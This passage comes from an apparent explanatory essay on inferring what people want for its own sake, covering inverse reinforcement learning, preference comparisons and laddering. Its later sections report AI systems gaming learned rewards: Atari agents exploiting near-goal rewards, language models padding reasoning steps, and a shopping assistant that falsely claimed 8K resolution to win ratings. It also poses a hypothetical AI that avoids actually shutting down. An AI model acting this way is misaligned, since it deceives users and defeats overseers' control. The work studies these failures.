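The ambiguity also arises beyond small examples. Kang traces the result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends it from finite lists of situations and actions to continuous ones, such as the amount of money in a savings account. The paper also proves that some estimates improve quickly with more data, with the squared error shrinking in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But this applies only to the aspects of reward that affect behaviour in the observed environment, and more data from that environment does not help identify the other aspects.

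Rewards are even harder to infer from behaviour when people respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies this case and seeks rewards that would lead to roughly the same strategic behaviour, rather than the agents' exact rewards. It shows that even this can be impossible for a learner that has seen only one fixed pair of strategies.

Economists usually avoid the ambiguity by fixing the reward for one action in every situation in advance. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, for example, the cost of a new engine was part of the model. Kang shows that the data then determine all the other rewards, and calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction" because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is reasonable when the aim is to describe current behaviour. In Dana's case, though, the obvious choice is to set the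 reward for resting to 0 on every day. This makes resting on a secure day no better than resting on a needy one, so it assumes that security is worthless. The learner will then reach reading B and predict that she keeps working on 69% of days.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning method, is designed to separate reward from anticipated reward automatically. Kang finds that it can succeed only under several restrictions, including that rewards depend on the situation and never on the action. For Dana, that would mean she neither likes nor dislikes working, which leaves only the reading in which a secure day is worth 0.89 and the prediction is 50%. The same behaviour can therefore give a prediction of 69% or 50%, depending on an assumption the researcher makes for convenience.

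### If the person may also be irrational

So far the learner has known how Dana gets from rewards to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers a learner that doesn't. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, we could reverse every reward in reading A and suppose that Dana reliably chooses badly. She would then hate security, quite like working, and act against her own interests most of the time.

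Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the original, because it only adds a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the rewards. Other absurd explanations are among the shortest that fit. In one, Dana wants nothing and simply behaves as she does. In another, she never plans ahead and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, so everything she does is an end.

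A realistic explanation is likely to be much longer, since it has to describe human biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is informal, and they call it a conjecture. The point about reversed rewards is better supported, though it assumes a programming language in which reversing things is easy.

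Watching Dana in a second environment can help with potential shaping, but it may not help when her planner is unknown, because that planner could produce any behaviour in the second environment too.

### How far ordinary psychology helps

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Nobody who knew Dana would seriously think that she hates security and keeps working by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a learner given a few of them could infer the rest from data.

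Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers a person's beliefs, biases and preferences together from their movements around a simple grid. The model allows for false beliefs and for a tendency to give in to immediate temptation. They also asked people to explain the same movements. A few actions often fit more than one explanation, but the model could reproduce the range of explanations people gave and predict which ones they would find plausible. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explored learning the biases from data instead and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

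Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could see her reasoning would know what she wanted.

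Even a rough assumption narrows the range for Dana a good deal. Suppose a secure day is worth between 0.5 and 3 to her. That rules out reading B and implies that she would work on between 13% and 59% of days once security was free. We could then predict that she would work less than she does now, which her behaviour alone did not show, but we could not say whether she would cut back a little or nearly stop. These bounds would also have to come from something other than the record of her working days.

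## What is learned by watching people in a second environment

A learner could not tell from Dana's working days why she works, because on every one of them work brought security and rest did not. The learner would find out much more from days when she was secure whether or not she worked. She could then get nothing from working except the work itself, so how often she still worked would show how much she liked it.

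### Working out Dana's reasons

Take reading A, in which Dana works for security, and reading B, in which she enjoys the work, and mix them. Let θ be the weight on reading A. A secure day is then worth 2θ to her, and a day's work is worth 0.8 − 1.8θ. Setting θ to 0 gives reading B, setting it to 1 gives reading A, and other values give all the other readings that fit her behaviour today. As long as security depends on work, the advantage of working is

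0.9 × 2θ + (0.8 − 1.8θ) = 0.8

The θ terms cancel, so her current behavior does not depend on θ. Once security is free, she will be secure tomorrow whether or not she works, so the first term disappears and the advantage of working is 0.8 − 1.8θ.

Suppose she then works on 40% of days. With λ at 1, that corresponds to an advantage of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. Solving 0.8 − 1.8θ = −0.41 gives a θ of about 0.67, so a secure day is worth about 1.34 to her and a day's work is worth about −0.41. The learner can then predict her behavior in environments it has never observed. For instance, if half of her rest days led to a secure day anyway, she would work on about 55% of days.

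Watching her for a hundred days with free security would narrow the estimate of θ to between roughly 0.45 and 0.89, while watching her present life would not narrow it at all, even over a hundred years.

### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone in one environment leaves anticipated reward undetermined, but that observing them in two can determine it. Suppose a learner knows exactly how someone behaves in two environments with the same situations and actions, and knows that the person's rewards are the same in both. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits, except that the same constant can be added to every reward.

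In any one environment, some changes to the rewards leave behaviour unchanged, such as the change from reading B to reading A. Two environments differ enough if adding a constant to the rewards is the only change that leaves behaviour unchanged in both. Most pairs should meet this condition, because any such change must satisfy one equation for every action in every situation, with only two unknowns per situation to adjust.

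Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. They build a table with a row for each action in each situation, and a column for each situation in each environment. An entry is 1 if the column's situation is the one the person is in and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the chance that the action leads to the column's situation. For Dana, with γ at 0.9, the table is:

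| | Secure (now) | Needy (now) | Secure (security free) | Needy (security free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a secure day | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Work on a needy day | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Rest on a secure day | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rest on a needy day | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |

The rank of such a table is the number of columns left after discarding any that the others could produce by adding and scaling. With n situations, the reward function is identifiable, up to a constant, exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. For Dana's table, the required rank is 3. The first two columns have the same sum as the last two, so one column is redundant. The other three are not, so the table has rank 3. If the second environment had been a copy of the first, the rank would have been 2.

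When Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 situations and five actions, every pair met the condition. But they also prove that some rewards stay hidden, however many environments a learner observes, whenever part of the situation changes regardless of what the person does. For example, Dana cannot change the weather in her town, so her choices never reveal how much she values a sunny day.

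That ignorance may be harmless. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls by chance. The table had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. Even so, rewards learned from two environments correctly predicted the firm's investments in a third, where productivity varied far more. The prediction held because the firm could not control its productivity there either. Similarly, not knowing how much Dana values sunshine makes no difference while she stays in her town, but it would start to matter if AI made travel free and she could choose her weather.

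Two environments can also differ only in how patient people are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the learner must guess the discount factors. In a toy problem with two people of different patience, for every pair of discount factors tested, exactly one reward function, up to a constant, reproduced both people's behaviour. About 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. So a reward function can be the only one that fits and still be wrong if the learner is mistaken about how people plan. Adding a third person helped a great deal, because only the true discount factors then fitted everyone.

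### When the second environment is too much like the first

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows people's behaviour exactly. In practice the learner has only a limited record of that behaviour, and many reward functions will fit the record nearly as well as the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward learned from such a record can perform badly in a new environment even when the rank condition holds.

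In their example, a person is either in a good situation, worth 1 a day, or in a bad one, worth 0. In the first environment, the next day is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the person does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action raises it by a small amount, β, if the person takes it in the bad situation. This pair meets the rank condition for any β above zero. But the person's actions hardly affect anything, so their behaviour hardly depends on what they want. A learner could conclude that the person prefers the bad situation to the good one, and this would fit their behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

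Now put the person in a third environment, where anyone in the bad situation can either stay there or move to the good one for ever. An assistant relying on the reversed reward would usually keep them where they were. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the average loss at 4.81, out of a possible total of about 16. (The formula they print for the third environment describes a slightly different one, where the loss would be only about 1.1, but 4.81 is correct for the version given here.)

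Dana's case has the same weakness if security becomes only slightly easier to get. Suppose work always brings a secure day, and rest brings one with probability q. The advantage of working is then 0.8 − 1.8θq. Any q above zero meets the rank condition, but the time needed to tell the two readings apart varies greatly with q. The last column below shows how many days it takes for the gap between them to reach two standard errors.

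| Chance that rest brings a secure day | Days worked, reading B | Days worked, reading A | Days of watching needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.0% | 68.6% | about 57,000 |
| 10% | 69.0% | 65.0% | about 540 |
| 25% | 69.0% | 58.7% | about 80 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 47.5% | about 19 |
| 100% | 69.0% | 26.9% | about 5 |

At 1%, the learner would have to watch her for more than 150 years. Slightly better sick pay would therefore reveal almost nothing about why she works, even though it meets the condition.

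Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that go unnoticed there, and the angle measures how far apart the two sets point. They prove that

loss in any new environment ≤ constant × fitting error / sin²(angle/2)

The constant tends to be large, so the formula is better for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting a loss. They also tested the idea on a simulated walker in a grid, with a north wind in one environment and an east wind in the other. Stronger winds made the angle larger. The learned rewards then worked better under a south wind, and also in a windless version where each action moved the walker in a different direction than before.

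Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that, if there is a limit on how large rewards can be, rewards learned in just one environment work tolerably well in very similar ones. The limit rules out a Dana for whom a secure day is worth 500, which is why the theorem is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny change can make a learned reward useless.

### Choosing environments as experiments

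Some environments reveal much more than others, so it helps if the learner can choose the environment. Amin and Singh (2016) introduced this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treating each environment as an experiment. They begin with an experimenter who can decide what every action leads to. The experimenter compares two situations by letting the person either stay in one or move to the other, and repeats this to find the best and worst situations. In each remaining situation, the experimenter offers a choice between staying and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent.

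Each experiment tests many situations at once and halves the remaining uncertainty about their rewards, so the number of experiments needed grows very slowly with the number of situations and the precision required. Fewer than 30 experiments would measure the rewards of a thousand situations to within 1% of the difference between the worst and best rewards. This method assumes that rewards depend only on the situation, so an experimenter would have to count "at work" as a situation to detect that Dana likes working.

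Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic. When the experimenter can only choose from a fixed list of environments, they suggest always picking the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea for people who act with some randomness. Its learner also has a fixed list of environments, and starts with a warm-up in which it watches the person in each one in turn. It can't yet choose environments well, because how much each one reveals depends on what the person wants, which the learner has yet to infer.

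After the warm-up, the learner uses its current estimate of the rewards to choose the next environment. For each candidate, it calculates how strongly the person's behaviour there would respond to a change in each aspect of the rewards, and compares this with how precisely it has already estimated that aspect. It picks the environment that should add the most information, observes the person there, updates its estimate and repeats the process.

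Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, doubling the number of demonstrations (recorded runs of behaviour) roughly halves the worst loss across the list. This rate depends on how many independent aspects of the rewards the list can reveal, but not on the length of the list. A learner that kept taking turns would not have this guarantee, because if only one environment in a hundred were informative, it would spend 99% of its time on the others.

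In a test with 100 mazes, choosing actively achieved with 20 demonstrations what taking turns achieved with 100. This fivefold saving is the largest reported, but it came from a version that skipped the warm-up, and the proof does not cover that version. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The benefit also depended on the list of environments. In tests on randomly generated problems, Villin and colleagues measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the environments on the list all differed from each other about equally, the loss was 0.18 for a learner that had seen only one of them, 0.032 for one that took them in turn and 0.029 for one that chose among them after a warm-up, so nearly all the improvement came from variety. When the list was more uneven, the losses were 0.24, 0.20 and 0.14, so choosing mattered more.

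The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. If walkers can't reach any goal, they have no reason to prefer one direction unless they like some squares along the way more than others. If they wander at random, the learner can infer that they have no preference among the squares. This is a crude version of the removal test, since it makes walking useless for reaching a goal and checks whether any preference remains.

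For environments outside the list, Villin and colleagues prove that the loss has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is a bias from aspects of the rewards that matter in the new environment but that no environment on the list reveals. Reducing this bias requires a different list, because neither more demonstrations nor a better choice from the same list reduces it.

### Second environments in human lives

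This bias is the main obstacle to predicting what people will want under AI, because nobody has yet lived in full abundance. Some people have come into money, such as by winning a lottery, but most of the people around them still had to work. If Dana inherited a fortune, her clients would still depend on her, and her friends would still be busy on weekdays. Watching her, or even many other heirs, would not show how much someone would value a day at the office in a town where nobody had to go to work.

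Experiments that remove one reason for an activity at a time may not show what people would do under abundance, which could remove several reasons at once. If either the pay or the company would be enough to keep Dana in her job, a learner that saw her lose only one of them at a time would never see her leave, even though she might leave if she lost both.

An experimenter can choose few environments for people. Villin and colleagues designed their method for settings where the environment is easy to change and demonstrations are hard to get, as in a robotics laboratory. With Dana, the reverse is mostly true. An assistant could watch her all day, but it could not give her lifelong security just to see what she did. Some of the most informative experiments would also be cruel, since the human equivalent of an unsolvable maze is a life in which nothing a person does makes them secure.

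Small experiments are more practical. An assistant could offer to have dinner delivered every evening for a month, and Dana could stop whenever she liked. If she still cooked on Sundays, that would be good evidence that she does not cook only to eat.

For larger changes, a learner has to use the ones that happen anyway. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose environment changes over time. Their theorem also allows for observing different people, provided they all have the same rewards, but this is risky to assume. Suppose Dana works on 69% of days for security, and a neighbour with a private income works on 69% of days for pleasure. If the learner assumes they have the same rewards, their records fit reading B perfectly. It will predict that Dana would work just as much if she were secure, when in fact she would work on 27% of days.

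People also have to understand the new environment and believe in it. Suppose reading A is true and AI has made every day secure, but Dana thinks she has only a 50% chance of being secure tomorrow if she rests today. She will work on 47.5% of days. A learner that assumes she trusts the new arrangement will infer that θ is 0.5 when it is really 1. In general, it will infer the true θ multiplied by the probability she assigns to being secure after a day's rest. If she does not believe in the free security at all, she will look exactly like someone who loves her work. A learner that started watching on the day the income arrived would therefore tend to mistake means for ends, and would need to find out what she believed before relying on its estimate.

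Finally, the theorems require people's rewards to be the same in both environments, but there is evidence that people's ends change with experience. Suppose Dana starts out as in reading A, disliking work by 1. After a year of free security, in which she takes on only the clients she likes, she no longer minds work and does it on 50% of days. The learner assumes she always felt this way, so it estimates that a secure day is worth 0.89 to her, when it is worth 2. It correctly predicts how often she works while security stays free. But if the income stopped and security depended on work again, it would predict that she works on 69% of days, when she would work on 86%. It would also underestimate the seriousness of losing the income by more than half.

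## Learning from preference comparisons, and the cost of recording a means as an end

Without waiting for Dana's life to change, a learner can show her pairs of short stretches of life, including some she has never lived through, and ask which she prefers. Engineers have trained AI systems on such comparisons for years, but the usual way of interpreting the answers tends to record means as ends.

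### From comparisons to rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The agent acts on the current estimate of the reward function, and the system picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better or the two as equally good, which takes about three to five seconds. The system adjusts its estimate to fit the answers so far, and the agent practises again using the new estimate. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand.

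To get from answers to rewards, the system needs a model of how people choose. The standard model is the rule that described Dana's choices between working and resting, with λ at 1 and the difference between the two clips' scores in place of the advantage. Each clip's score is simple:

standard score = sum of the rewards during the clip

Nothing that happens after a clip ends affects its score.

People don't seem to judge clips that way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clip, so the standard model ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher.

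The experiment used a game in which a van makes a delivery. Participants were told the dollar value of each outcome, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, so the true rewards were known. The data contain 1,812 choices by 50 people, each between two clips of the game. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to choose the clip that did more for the van's prospects. A model that counted both the rewards in each clip and the van's prospects at its start and end gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for a model that used only the sum of rewards and 50% for a coin toss.

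That is a modest improvement, and with enough comparisons the van learned to drive almost perfectly with both models. But the sum-of-rewards model did worse than driving at random until Knox and colleagues added comparisons chosen to improve its performance.

### What the standard method learns instead

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that they call the bootstrapped return:

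score = sum of the rewards before the clip's last situation + anticipated reward from that situation onwards

Suppose, as before, that Dana rates standing in the supermarket queue at −1 but expects a total of 4 from the queue onwards, because dinner follows. Staying on the sofa is worth 0, now and later. She compares two clips that start at her front door, one ending in the queue and the other on the sofa. She would choose the queue clip 27% of the time if she counted only the rewards during the clips, and 98% of the time if she also counted what comes next.

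A learner that fits the standard model to the 98% will infer that queueing is worth 4 more to her than sitting on the sofa. More generally, Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose by bootstrapped return and the standard method has unlimited comparisons of single steps, the best-fitting rewards are people's anticipated rewards plus a constant. The two steps in each comparison must start from the same situation, and the comparisons must link all the situations, directly or through a chain.

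In the proof, the reward of the shared starting situation cancels, so people's choices depend only on the difference in anticipated reward. The standard model can reproduce those choices perfectly by treating anticipated reward as reward, so engineers would see no sign of a problem in the data. The argument holds even if people's expectations are wrong. If Dana wrongly believed that a queue led to dinner, the learner would record that queue as something she likes. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and anticipated reward.

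There is some evidence that this happens in practice, though part of it is weaker than it looks. Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots trained on 1,400 answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned reward function had also come to reward whatever usually comes before a high reward. A program gave those answers by comparing the true rewards within each clip, so they aren't evidence of how people choose, although both Marklund papers cite the remark in support of their account of human choice. The same study offers better evidence from a racing game, in which human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing another car.

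### How little conflation does harm

Marklund and colleagues call the mistake conflation and measure its degree with a number β, which is above 0 and at most 1:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × anticipated reward

The equation may hold only after we add a constant to the learned rewards or multiply them all by a positive number, since neither changes which behaviour is best. Anticipated reward here is the expected total above the long-run average, which keeps it finite when life never ends. Single-step comparisons give β = 1.

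Even a small β can be disastrous, although it rewards a machine for making progress. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example. In Dana's terms, most days are ordinary and worth 0. On one ordinary day in a hundred, on average, she gets the chance to queue for tickets to a concert she loves. A day of queueing (the means) is worth −1. The next day she can either go to the concert (the end), which is worth 20, or stay in the queue. After the concert, ordinary days resume.

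In the paper, M is the worth of the end and ε is the daily chance of reaching the means, so here M = 20 and ε = 1/100. Suppose the learner gets every reward right except the one for queueing, which it records as M/20 = 1.

| | Days per cycle | True reward per day | Learned reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Queueing | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Concert | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Average over the cycle | 102 in total | 0.19 | 0.21 |
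| Queueing for ever | | −1 | 1 |

An assistant that maximised the learned reward would keep Dana in the queue for ever, which is the worst life available to her, even though it had learned exactly how much she loves the concert. By the paper's formulas, β is only about 0.10 here, and any value above about 0.06 has the same result.

The paper's diagram uses the same M but sets ε to 1/15. A cycle then takes 17 days and earns 21/17, or about 1.24 a day, under the learned reward. Queueing earns 1 a day, so an assistant with the M/20 error would still take Dana to the concert. That error does harm only when ε is below 1/19. With the diagram's numbers, β has to exceed about 0.13.

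Marklund and colleagues prove that any minimum degree of conflation, however small, leads to endless queueing if M is large enough and ε small enough. The bounds in their proof are loose. For β = 0.01, the proof requires M to exceed 90,000, but a direct calculation for the example shows that an M of about 152 is enough when the chance to queue comes once in 300 days. At β = 1 and ε = 1/100, M only has to exceed about 1.01, so the assistant goes wrong in practically every case where the concert is worth the queue.

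Conflation does harm where potential shaping would not, because Dana earns the extra reward again every day under conflation. Under potential shaping, she would earn almost nothing extra for a day that begins and ends in the queue.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies a related error, in which the learner records an action's advantage as its reward. Marklund and colleagues note that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the learner gets the advantages exactly right, though approximate advantages did badly in tests. Even exact advantages can be relied on only while the environment stays the same. Reading B of Dana's working days makes this mistake by recording the 0.8 advantage of working as a liking for work, which does no harm until security is free.

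### Where the error is severe

Two properties of the environment make conflating means with ends so damaging in the concert example. The concert, the end, is very rewarding but can't happen often. Queueing, the means, has a high anticipated reward and is available every day, but is itself much worse than the average day. Removing the need to queue would make matters worse, because the learner would still assign queueing a value of 1 even if the tickets came by post.

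Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained machines on nine games and reported some cases where a machine exploited the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues interpret two of the games as showing conflation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The machine climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, and a video shows that its learned reward was high as it climbed. In Private Eye, the machine kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped at him and missed, which suggests it was also earning learned reward for nearly catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat this reward for near misses as a separate fault.

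Their other examples are hypothetical. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist trained on comparisons of transcripts might learn that a minute's abstention is good in itself. A cured patient would leave, so the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Similarly, if people want an AI system to shut down and reward it for steps towards doing so, it may earn the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely without ever shutting down.

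Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about small errors only for the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture.

Language models can fail in a similar way. Engineers train some models on mathematics problems by rewarding individual steps of the reasoning, which are means to a correct answer. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that when training adds up these rewards, models exploit the steps that earn most, and training collapses almost at once. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), one such habit is to keep producing "thinking" steps without solving the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes models that pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation*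 greatly reduced the problem by counting only the lowest reward among the steps, so that adding good ones earns nothing. These cases support the warning about means that a machine can repeat, but they don't show that people's comparisons would produce the error, because engineers chose to reward the steps.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the role of anticipation more directly. They trained language models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customer. When the customer rated each conversation before learning how the purchase turned out, ratings rose during training while the true benefit to the customer fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that two products had 8K resolution when none on offer did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and true benefit rose. An online study with human participants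 also favoured the assistants trained with simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues show that an AI system trained on anticipated reward can learn to inflate people's expectations. They did not test whether a learner could tell which parts of a purchase people wanted for their own sake. Most comparisons used to train language models would not help a learner do this, because they involve single replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that the rival models of choice hardly differ for single-step decisions. They leave tests of the bootstrapped return to future work.

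### Recovering ends from people with false beliefs

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose estimating two sets of numbers from the comparisons, one for reward and one for anticipated reward. They imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where every step reduces its reward by 1. Clip A takes the robot left and reduces its reward by 1, while clip B takes it right and reduces its reward by 2. Someone who thinks there is a dead end on the left prefers B. Someone who thinks that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right may prefer A, because it looks like a short cut.

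Both people want the treasure. If the short cut doesn't exist, a learner whose model correctly leaves it out, and which treats people as knowing this too, will infer that the second person likes having the robot on the left. A learner that estimates anticipated reward separately can attribute the preference to that person's belief about what comes next. *SP3O* (2026) also adds a value for the last situation and action to a clip's score, but it trains the machine without learning a reward function.

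Marklund and Van Roy derive their model from two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures a person's preferences among whole futures and gambles between them. The second is that the person has some picture of how life continues after any clip. The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future that starts with it and continues as they picture it. The picture can be wrong, but it must not include any clip that has a lasting effect on how often each situation occurs.

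These axioms imply that some pair of reward and anticipated reward accounts for all the person's choices between clips. In every such pair, the reward correctly represents what the person wants from whole futures. False beliefs can only add the same constant to all the rewards.

Comparisons can separate reading A, in which Dana works for security, from reading B, in which she enjoys the work, because they can vary things that she can't vary by acting. No record of her actions in her present life could do this. She can't choose whether today is already secure, or rest and be sure of waking up secure tomorrow, but she can say which she would prefer. The table gives the chance that she picks the first option, if she chooses by bootstrapped return and discounts tomorrow at 0.9 as before.

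| Comparison | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Work and wake up secure, or rest and wake up needy | 69% | 69% |
| Work or rest today, and wake up secure either way | 27% | 69% |
| Rest on a secure day or rest on a needy day, and wake up needy either way | 88% | 50% |

When the question specifies that she wakes up secure whichever option she picks, her answers match what she would do once security was guaranteed. The question is therefore a hypothetical removal test. Because both options end in the same situation, anticipated reward cancels out of the comparison, and even the standard method would interpret her answer correctly.

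Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and therefore placed a high value on every corner. The method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to get the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square 0. At three to five seconds per comparison, a real person would need 12 to 21 hours to make that many.

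Learning was slower when the simulated person placed more weight on the future. Comparing only clips that ended on the same square made it faster. Comparing whole histories, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does, also limits the effect of anticipation, but makes it harder to work out which parts of a history people liked.

### Limits of the remedy

Like inference from two environments, the method assumes the person's reward function is fixed, so Dana's comparisons today could at best show what she wants now.

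The method also assumes that the person comparing clips chooses by bootstrapped return, or by the rewards during the clip alone, which is the special case where anticipated reward is 0 everywhere. Some people may instead judge how good the decisions in a clip were, and the method fails if they also have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through the left wall would approve when it moves into that wall, and the learner would record the move as rewarding in itself.

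The experiment with the delivery van gives some reason to worry about this. The model that best fitted people's choices scored each clip by how much the van's prospects improved, subtracting the value of the starting situation. If Dana judged clips that way, she would be equally likely to choose resting on a secure day or resting on a needy day under both readings, because the better day also starts from a better position. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the starting situation to their model. A learner that did so could no longer use that comparison to measure how much Dana values security, and would depend more on comparisons in which work and rest lead to the same outcome.

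Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's judgments fit the model. Training people to judge clips by a given rule worked well within one task, but for one of the models it failed when people had to apply what they had learned to a new task, possibly because the training was too tiring. Rewording the question helped only in some settings.

Finally, the comparisons have to cover the life the learner is meant to predict. If every clip shows Dana's clients depending on her, the learner can't infer from her answers how she would feel about work that nobody needed. The second axiom also excludes people who believe that a clip would change the rest of their lives, as a guaranteed income might. Even a question about a single day works only if Dana accepts its premise. If she works for security and doubts the question's assurance that she would wake up secure after a day's rest,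 the learner will overestimate how much she likes work, just as it would if it observed her living on an income she didn't trust.

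## Asking people why they want something

A learner can't be sure what Dana wants for its own sake from watching her or showing her pairs of clips, so it could ask for her reasons. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants that because sickness is painful. He can't give a reason for hating pain, so Hume calls avoiding it an "ultimate end".

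Hume adds that the man might want health because he needs it for his work, want work for the money, and want money for the pleasure it buys. An income from AI gives him no reason to stop exercising if he does it to avoid pain, but it might if he does it to stay fit for work. He could truthfully give either answer, so a questioner who heard only one could easily be wrong about whether he would keep exercising.

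### A network of reasons

De Font-Reaulx joins such chains into a network, in which some of the things a person values get their worth from others. In symbols, the sum given earlier is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here V(o) is the total worth of an outcome o to the person, r(o) is its worth for its own sake, and each Impact is the instrumental value that o gets from another outcome x.

Impact includes only what the person thinks o would cause. If most people who get a flu vaccine are nurses, someone who has had one is more likely to work near flu patients, but the vaccine didn't cause that.

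Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 0.20 to 0.05. She expects −0.5 from flu with the vaccine and −2 without it, so the vaccine's Impact is 1.5. She also hates needles, so r is −1. The total is 0.5, so she goes to the clinic. If flu disappears, both risks are 0 and only the −1 remains, so she stops going.

The formula also covers changes further along the chain, because V(x) includes whatever x leads to. Suppose lost wages account for 4 of the 10 points in Miriam's −10 for flu. Once AI gives her an income that doesn't depend on work, flu counts as −6 and the vaccine's Impact falls to 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. That no longer outweighs the needle, so she stops getting vaccinated even though the flu and the vaccine are the same as before. Nobody could have predicted this from a ranking of her preferences, because a ranking leaves out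 her reasons.

These predictions all depend on r, and de Font-Reaulx gives no way to measure it. Miriam's visits to the clinic show only that r is above −1.5. Repeatedly asking her why seems to help because her answers eventually reach something she wants for its own sake, but the means to it can also have their own r. Hume's man, for example, may enjoy running as well as want to be healthy, and he might never mention the enjoyment if each question asks only for a further reason.

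### Collecting the chains

Consumer researchers collect such chains with a method called laddering. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), the plan for an interview study, describes an interviewer who starts from something concrete, usually a product feature, and keeps asking why it matters. The answers move from the feature to its consequences and then to the person's values. The study will also ask people to rank their chains by relevance. A learner would need something similar, because a chain alone doesn't show how much each reason matters.

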